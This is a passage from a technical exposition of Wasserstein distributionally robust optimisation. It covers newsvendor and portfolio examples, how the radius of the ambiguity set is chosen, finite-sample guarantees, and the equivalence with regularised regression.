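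The worst distribution for an order of 117.2 lowers the demands of 60, 85, 95 and 100 by 5.6 each. It also moves four fifths of the probability at 120 down by 5.6, and leaves the other fifth and the demand of 140 unchanged. The six data points therefore become seven values, the most possible under Gao and Kleywegt's result. Under the order-1 distance, the opponent could do equally well by lowering a single demand a long way, which Byeon considers a pathological feature of order-1 sets.

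Keeping the order at 120 would lower the order-2 guarantee by less than 1. That guarantee is higher than the 677 under the order-1 distance because the order-2 set is smaller. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance, so every distribution in the order-2 set is also in the order-1 set.

Protection lowers the order even at a critical ratio of 0.8, where a seller might expect it to mean more stock. Lower demand always hurts a seller who maximises profit, so the opponent lowers it. If the seller instead minimises cost including lost revenue, the opponent raises demand, and the order rises by (r/2)·√(p/c) to about 125.6.

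### Distance combined with mean and variance

Fixing the mean removes this disagreement between profit and cost. Singh and Zhang fix both the mean and the variance, require demand to be non-negative, and limit the squared distance from the recorded demands. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution. As the radius grows, the distance limit stops restricting the set and the order approaches Scarf's. Their example uses monthly sales of Tesla cars in the United States, with a lost sale costing about $20,000 and an unsold car about $10,000. There the order approaches Scarf's 12,930 cars, with a worst-case expected cost of about $121 million.

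A seller may instead doubt the mean and variance themselves. In *Newsvendor under Mean-Variance Ambiguity and Misspecification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used each month's sales of a brand of drinking water to estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval for mean daily demand. The next month's mean fell inside the interval only 2 times out of 11. Their model lets the opponent choose a distribution outside Scarf's set, with a penalty that depends on its distance from the set.

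This can reverse a natural property of the rule, that a higher price leads to a larger order. Suppose the charge is 0.1 per squared unit, and keep the running example's mean of 100, standard deviation of 30 and unit cost of 2. By the same reasoning as for the order-2 distance, the seller takes Scarf's order and subtracts 2.5 times the price. When the price rises from 10 to 15, Scarf's order rises from 122.5 to 132.4, but the seller's order falls from 97.5 to 94.9. A higher price makes each lost sale more costly, so the opponent finds it worthwhile to lower demand further.

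## How the radius is chosen and what it then guarantees

The last two sections took the radius as given, but a seller has to choose it. The right size depends on whether the seller wants to correct an overoptimistic profit forecast or improve the decision, and a radius that does the first does not necessarily do the second.

### Why decisions tuned to a sample disappoint

In the extreme case, the seller has recorded only one day of demand, with the same price, cost and normal distribution as before. Under sample-average approximation, the seller orders that day's demand, d units, and forecasts a profit of 8d. This forecast averages 800 over all the days the seller might have recorded, but the orders earn only about 631 on average because the next day's demand is a new draw.

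The gap is systematic. A seller who knew the distribution would order 125 and earn 716 on average. On any sample, the order that fits best looks at least as profitable as an order of 125, and the sample's estimate of the profit from 125 is correct on average. So the forecast averages at least 716, but no order can earn more than 716 on average. This is the optimiser's curse, or overfitting, described in the first section.

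The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose ten funds all have a true mean return of 5 per cent, and an investor's independent estimates of those means have a standard error of 4 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 11 per cent, so an investor who picks that fund expects a return of about 11 per cent but earns 5 per cent on average.

A Wasserstein set can correct the profit forecast without improving the order quantity. With an order-1 set of radius r, the seller with one recorded day still orders d, but the guaranteed profit is 10r lower. A radius of about 17 would make the forecast right on average.

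### A radius large enough to contain the truth

The basic guarantee is the one that Delage and Ye's moment sets gave. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β, then with at least that probability

true expected cost of the robust decision ≤ its worst-case expected cost.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the right-hand side a certificate, and the probability that the inequality holds its reliability.

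To use the guarantee, the seller needs to know how far the empirical distribution is likely to be from the true one. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, gave an answer for any sample size. In the version that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use, N is the number of independent observations and m, the number of uncertain quantities, is above 2. For a radius ε of at most 1, the probability that the order-1 distance is ε or more is at most

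c₁·e^(−c₂Nε^m).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the tails of the true distribution. Setting the bound equal to β and solving for ε gives the radius

ε = (log(c₁/β)/(c₂N))^(1/m),

which shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/m). With one uncertain quantity the exponent is −1/2 instead. This table starts from 100 observations and shows how many are necessary to reduce the radius.

| Uncertain quantities | To halve the radius | To cut it to a tenth |
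|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

To halve the radius, a seller with one product can collect 400 days of records, but a seller with ten products would need 280 years of daily records.

No better analysis can remove this slowness in general. Suppose ten products each have demand between 40 and 160, spread evenly and independently. Cutting each range in half divides the possible outcomes into 1,024 boxes. After 1,024 days, more than a third of the boxes are still empty on average, and the true probability in an empty box has to be moved some distance to reach a recorded day. Halving these distances takes boxes half as wide, of which there are over a million, and so about a million days. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) confirms that the rate for a d-dimensional distribution is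 exactly N^(−1/d). The average distance shrinks faster for simpler distributions. Fournier and Guillin show that it shrinks like N^(−1/2) if demand for the ten products is always one of two combinations.

The theorem also requires light tails, meaning that the average of e^(|Z|^a) must be finite for some a above 1, where Z is the uncertain quantity. Any bounded demand meets this condition, but exponentially distributed demand does not.

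Even with one product, the guarantee is cautious. In one dimension, the order-1 distance between two distributions is the area between their cumulative curves, which give the probability that demand is at or below each level. If demand lies between 40 and 160, then after 100 observations a standard inequality keeps the gap between the observed and true curves below 0.136 everywhere, with 95 per cent confidence. The area is then at most 120 × 0.136 = 16.3. If demand is in fact uniform over this range, the best order is 136 and earns 704 on average, but a radius of 16.3 cuts the guaranteed profit to about 541. The actual distance between the observed and true distributions averages only about 3.8.

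### What happens as the data accumulate

The Wasserstein guarantee eventually becomes exact, unlike the guarantees from moment sets and the large-deviations rule. If the set contains the true distribution, every other distribution in it lies within twice the radius of the true one. Each unit of distance changes the newsvendor's expected profit by at most 10, so the guarantee differs from the true expected profit by at most 20 times the radius. This difference shrinks to zero with the radius. For normal demand, the guaranteed profit rises towards 716.

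Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove this consistency for a wide class of costs. The seller lets β fall as N grows, for instance as e^(−√N), so that the sets miss the true distribution only finitely many times. The worst-case value then converges to the lowest attainable expected cost, and every limit of the robust decisions is optimal. They assume that the cost grows at most linearly with the distance and does not jump upward as the outcome moves away from a point.

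The second requirement can fail. Suppose a contract fines the seller whenever a customer goes unserved, demand is always exactly 100 and the seller stocks 100. The seller never pays the fine. But every positive radius allows a distribution in which demand is always slightly above 100, so the worst-case probability of a fine is 1 however much data there is.

### Covering the decision instead of the distribution

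Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the radius from the theorem. The constants in its formula make the set larger than necessary, and the formula ignores the data. The certificate may also be valid when the true distribution lies outside the set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) adds that, as the sample grows, the smallest radius with a valid guarantee often shrinks much faster than the theorem's radius.

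In the uniform example, the daily profit from an order of 136 has a standard deviation of about 313, so its average over 100 days has a standard error of about 31. For an order fixed in advance, subtracting 52 from the sample average gives a valid lower bound with 95 per cent confidence. The worst-case average over a Wasserstein set is the sample average minus 10 times the radius, so a radius of 5.2 is enough. The standard error shrinks like 1/√N whether the profit comes from one product or ten, so the radius can shrink at that rate too, however many quantities are uncertain.

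Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a rule. They choose the smallest radius at which, with a probability such as 95 per cent, the set contains some distribution, not necessarily the true one, under which the truly best decision is optimal.

Forecasting is the simplest case, where the forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean. Suppose mean demand is 100, but 100 recorded days average 103. A forecast of 100 is optimal only for a distribution with mean 100, and the smallest change to the data that produces one is to lower every recorded demand by 3. The necessary radius is therefore the error in the sample mean. If demand has a standard deviation of 30, this error is below 5.9 with 95 per cent confidence. For ten independent products with the same standard deviation, using straight-line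 distance, the bound is 12.8. Four times as much data would halve both bounds.

The rule requires the slope of the cost with respect to the decision to have a finite variance and change smoothly with the data. This excludes the newsvendor's cost, whose slope jumps where demand equals the order. The result is also asymptotic, since it holds as N grows while the number of uncertain quantities stays fixed. It therefore does not cover small samples of many quantities, where a decision maker most wants protection.

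Gao (2020) proved in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, for one fixed decision, the true expected cost exceeds the sample average by more than L·√(τt/N) with probability at most e^(−t). Here L is the most that the cost can rise per unit of distance, τ measures how widely the true distribution spreads, and N is the sample size. If the cost keeps rising at rate L for very distant outcomes, the worst-case expected cost over an order-1 set is exactly the sample average plus L times the radius. A radius of √(τt/N) is then enough for the worst case to be at least the true expected cost with probability at least 1 − e^(−t).

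To extend the guarantee to all decisions at once, it is enough to check a fine grid of them, because similar decisions have similar costs. The radius depends on the number of grid points only through its logarithm, so for a decision with d parameters it is of the order of √(d/N), apart from logarithmic factors. The true cost is then at most the worst-case cost plus a remainder of about 1/N, which comes from the spacing of the grid.

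Gao's result also requires an assumption about the true distribution. For the order-1 distance, the average of e^(a|Z|²) must be finite for some positive a, so the tails can be no heavier than a normal distribution's. Heavy-tailed demand, like the book sales discussed earlier, does not meet this condition. The constants are also still conservative. For demand between 40 and 160, 100 observations and 95 per cent confidence, the general formula gives a radius of about 29, compared with 16.3 above. The improvement is that the radius shrinks faster as observations are added when there are many uncertain quantities.

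One application is a newsvendor who sets each order from a list of features, such as customer profiles and economic indicators. The cost has two slopes, which in the running example are 2 for each unit left over and 8 in lost profit for each unit short. The proof can use only the smaller slope for the worst case but must use the larger one for the sampling error, so the radius has to be four times as large. In a portfolio application, the number of shares does not appear in the radius, but the radius depends on the typical size of the whole vector of returns, which tends to grow with that number.

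### Letting the data choose

The theory mostly gives the rate at which the radius should shrink, and in practice the decision maker finds its actual size by testing. In the holdout method, the decision maker sets some observations aside, solves the problem on the rest for several candidate radii, and keeps the radius whose decision does best on the observations set aside. In k-fold cross-validation, the decision maker divides the data into k parts, repeats this with each part set aside in turn, and averages the resulting radii.

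These methods compare radii by the decisions they lead to, so they cannot help a newsvendor who uses an order-1 set. The newsvendor places the same order at nearly every radius, so nearly all the candidates earn the same profit on the test data. The methods can help an investor, because the radius changes the portfolio.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested the methods on simulated returns for ten assets. Each return is the sum of a normal factor common to all assets and a normal term specific to that asset. The mean of the specific term rises from 3 per cent for the first asset to 30 per cent for the tenth, and its spread rises from 2.5 to 25 per cent. The investor minimises the expected loss plus ten times the average loss over the worst fifth of outcomes. Because the researchers chose the true distribution, they could compute each portfolio's true performance.

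They first varied the radius with 30, 300 and 3,000 observations, repeating each case 200 times. A larger radius moved the portfolio towards equal holdings. True performance improved as the radius grew to a critical value, then got worse. The reliability of the certificate rose with the radius and jumped towards 1 near the same critical value. If this pattern were general, an investor could get the best portfolio and a reliable certificate from one radius. The pattern appeared in all their simulations, but they could not prove that it always holds.

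Next they chose the radius by the holdout method, setting aside a fifth of the data, and by five-fold cross-validation. They compared the resulting portfolios with those from sample-average approximation and from a set built from a goodness-of-fit test. The Wasserstein portfolios tended to perform best. Sample-average approximation overestimated performance, especially with few observations, while both robust methods tended to give conservative estimates. Cross-validation improved the robust portfolios slightly over the holdout method and made their certificates much more reliable, but it took five times as much computation.

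Choosing the radius for performance can still leave the certificate less reliable than the investor wants. To make it more reliable, they used bootstrapping. The investor draws 50 new samples of N observations from the data, with replacement. Each sample leaves out about a third of the original observations, which serve as test data. The investor picks the smallest radius whose certificate holds on the test data in, say, 90 per cent of the samples.

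With reliability targets of 90 and 75 per cent, the Wasserstein certificates were noticeably more reliable than required. The researchers suspect that overlap between the samples biased the radii. They also added a constant safety margin, chosen in the same way, to the cost forecast by sample-average approximation, and the reliability of that forecast came close to the target. So an investor who wants only a reliable forecast does not need a set of distributions, and the reason to use one is that it gives better portfolios.

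All the chosen radii shrank at roughly 1/√N. At that rate, going from 30 to 3,000 observations would cut the radius to about a tenth of its size, whereas the theorem's rate for ten assets would cut it only to 63 per cent. The faster rate agrees with the later theory, but the test was an easy one because the simulated returns were independent and light-tailed, and their distribution never changed.

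In a final test, they used the sets to put upper and lower bounds on the probability that a chosen portfolio beats the three riskiest assets together. The cross-validated radii shrank faster than before. The researchers conjecture that this is because the test involves no decision, so the radius has to allow for sampling noise but not for the optimiser's curse.

### When a Wasserstein set equals a penalty

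Statisticians have long fought overfitting by adding a penalty for large coefficients, a practice known as regularisation. For some problems a Wasserstein set does exactly the same thing. Blanchet and colleagues prove this for linear regression, which predicts a response Y from predictors X as βᵀX. Suppose the opponent can change the predictors but not the responses, and the order-2 distance has radius r. Then

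min over β of max over P of E_P[(Y − βᵀX)²] = min over β of (√MSE(β) + r·‖β‖)²,

where MSE(β) is the average squared error on the data.

With one predictor, the proof is short. Let e_i be the error on observation i. If the opponent moves the predictor by t_i, the error becomes e_i − βt_i. The root-mean-square of the t_i cannot exceed r, so by the triangle inequality for root-mean-squares, the new root-mean-square error is at most the old one plus |β|r. The opponent reaches this bound by making each t_i proportional to e_i, with the sign that makes the error larger.

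Suppose a seller predicts demand from temperature. The temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the best fit on the data is 4 extra units per degree, and the remaining root-mean-square error is 20 units. With a radius of 1 degree, the seller minimises

√(400 + 25(β − 4)²) + |β|,

and the coefficient drops from 4 to about 3.2. Above a radius of about 3.5 degrees it is zero, and the seller ignores the temperature.

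With several predictors, the distance measure determines the penalty. If distance is the largest change in any one predictor, ‖β‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. This gives the square-root LASSO, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. If distance is straight-line distance, ‖β‖ is the Euclidean length of β. For logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the order-1 set adds r·‖β‖ to the average loss.

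The exact equality depends on the opponent being free to move the predictors anywhere. For the order-1 distance, the cost must also keep its steepest slope for very distant outcomes. Under weaker conditions the penalty is an approximation. Gao shows that for smooth costs, an order-2 set adds the radius times the root-mean-square slope of the cost at the data points, with an error proportional to the square of the radius. A slope penalty also explains why an order-1 radius doesn't change the newsvendor's decision, since it adds the same 10r to the cost of every order quantity of interest.

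The radius and the penalty weight are the same number here, so a rule for choosing one also sets the other. For the square-root LASSO, the rule of Blanchet and colleagues makes the weight proportional to a normal quantile divided by √N. Going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises the weight by only about 44 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The seller can use the rule without knowing how noisy demand is. In their tests on simulated and real data, it performed about as well as cross-validation, without solving the problem again for every candidate weight.

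Kuhn and colleagues also connect DRO to adversarial training in machine learning. Adversarial training fits a model to adversarial examples, which are existing data points altered to mislead it. The worst distribution in a Wasserstein set has a similar form because, as Gao and Kleywegt showed, it is formed by moving each data point to where the loss is high. Adversarial training typically limits how far each point can move, whereas a Wasserstein set limits the average movement, so a few points can account for all of it.

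### When the future differs from the data

All of these radius rules assume that the records and the future come from the same distribution. If the distribution of future demand instead lies within an order-1 distance s of the past one, then by the triangle inequality a set that contains the past distribution at radius r will contain the future one at radius r + s. With r = 5 and s = 10, the newsvendor's guaranteed profit falls by 150 instead of 50, and a longer record can reduce only the 50 due to r. Gao notes that several studies of changing distributions therefore keep the radius fixed as the sample grows.

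The seller has to judge s separately. Randomly splitting the records for cross-validation hides changes over time, because both parts come from the same period. Fitting on earlier months and testing on later ones reveals them, as it did in the drinking-water study in the previous section.
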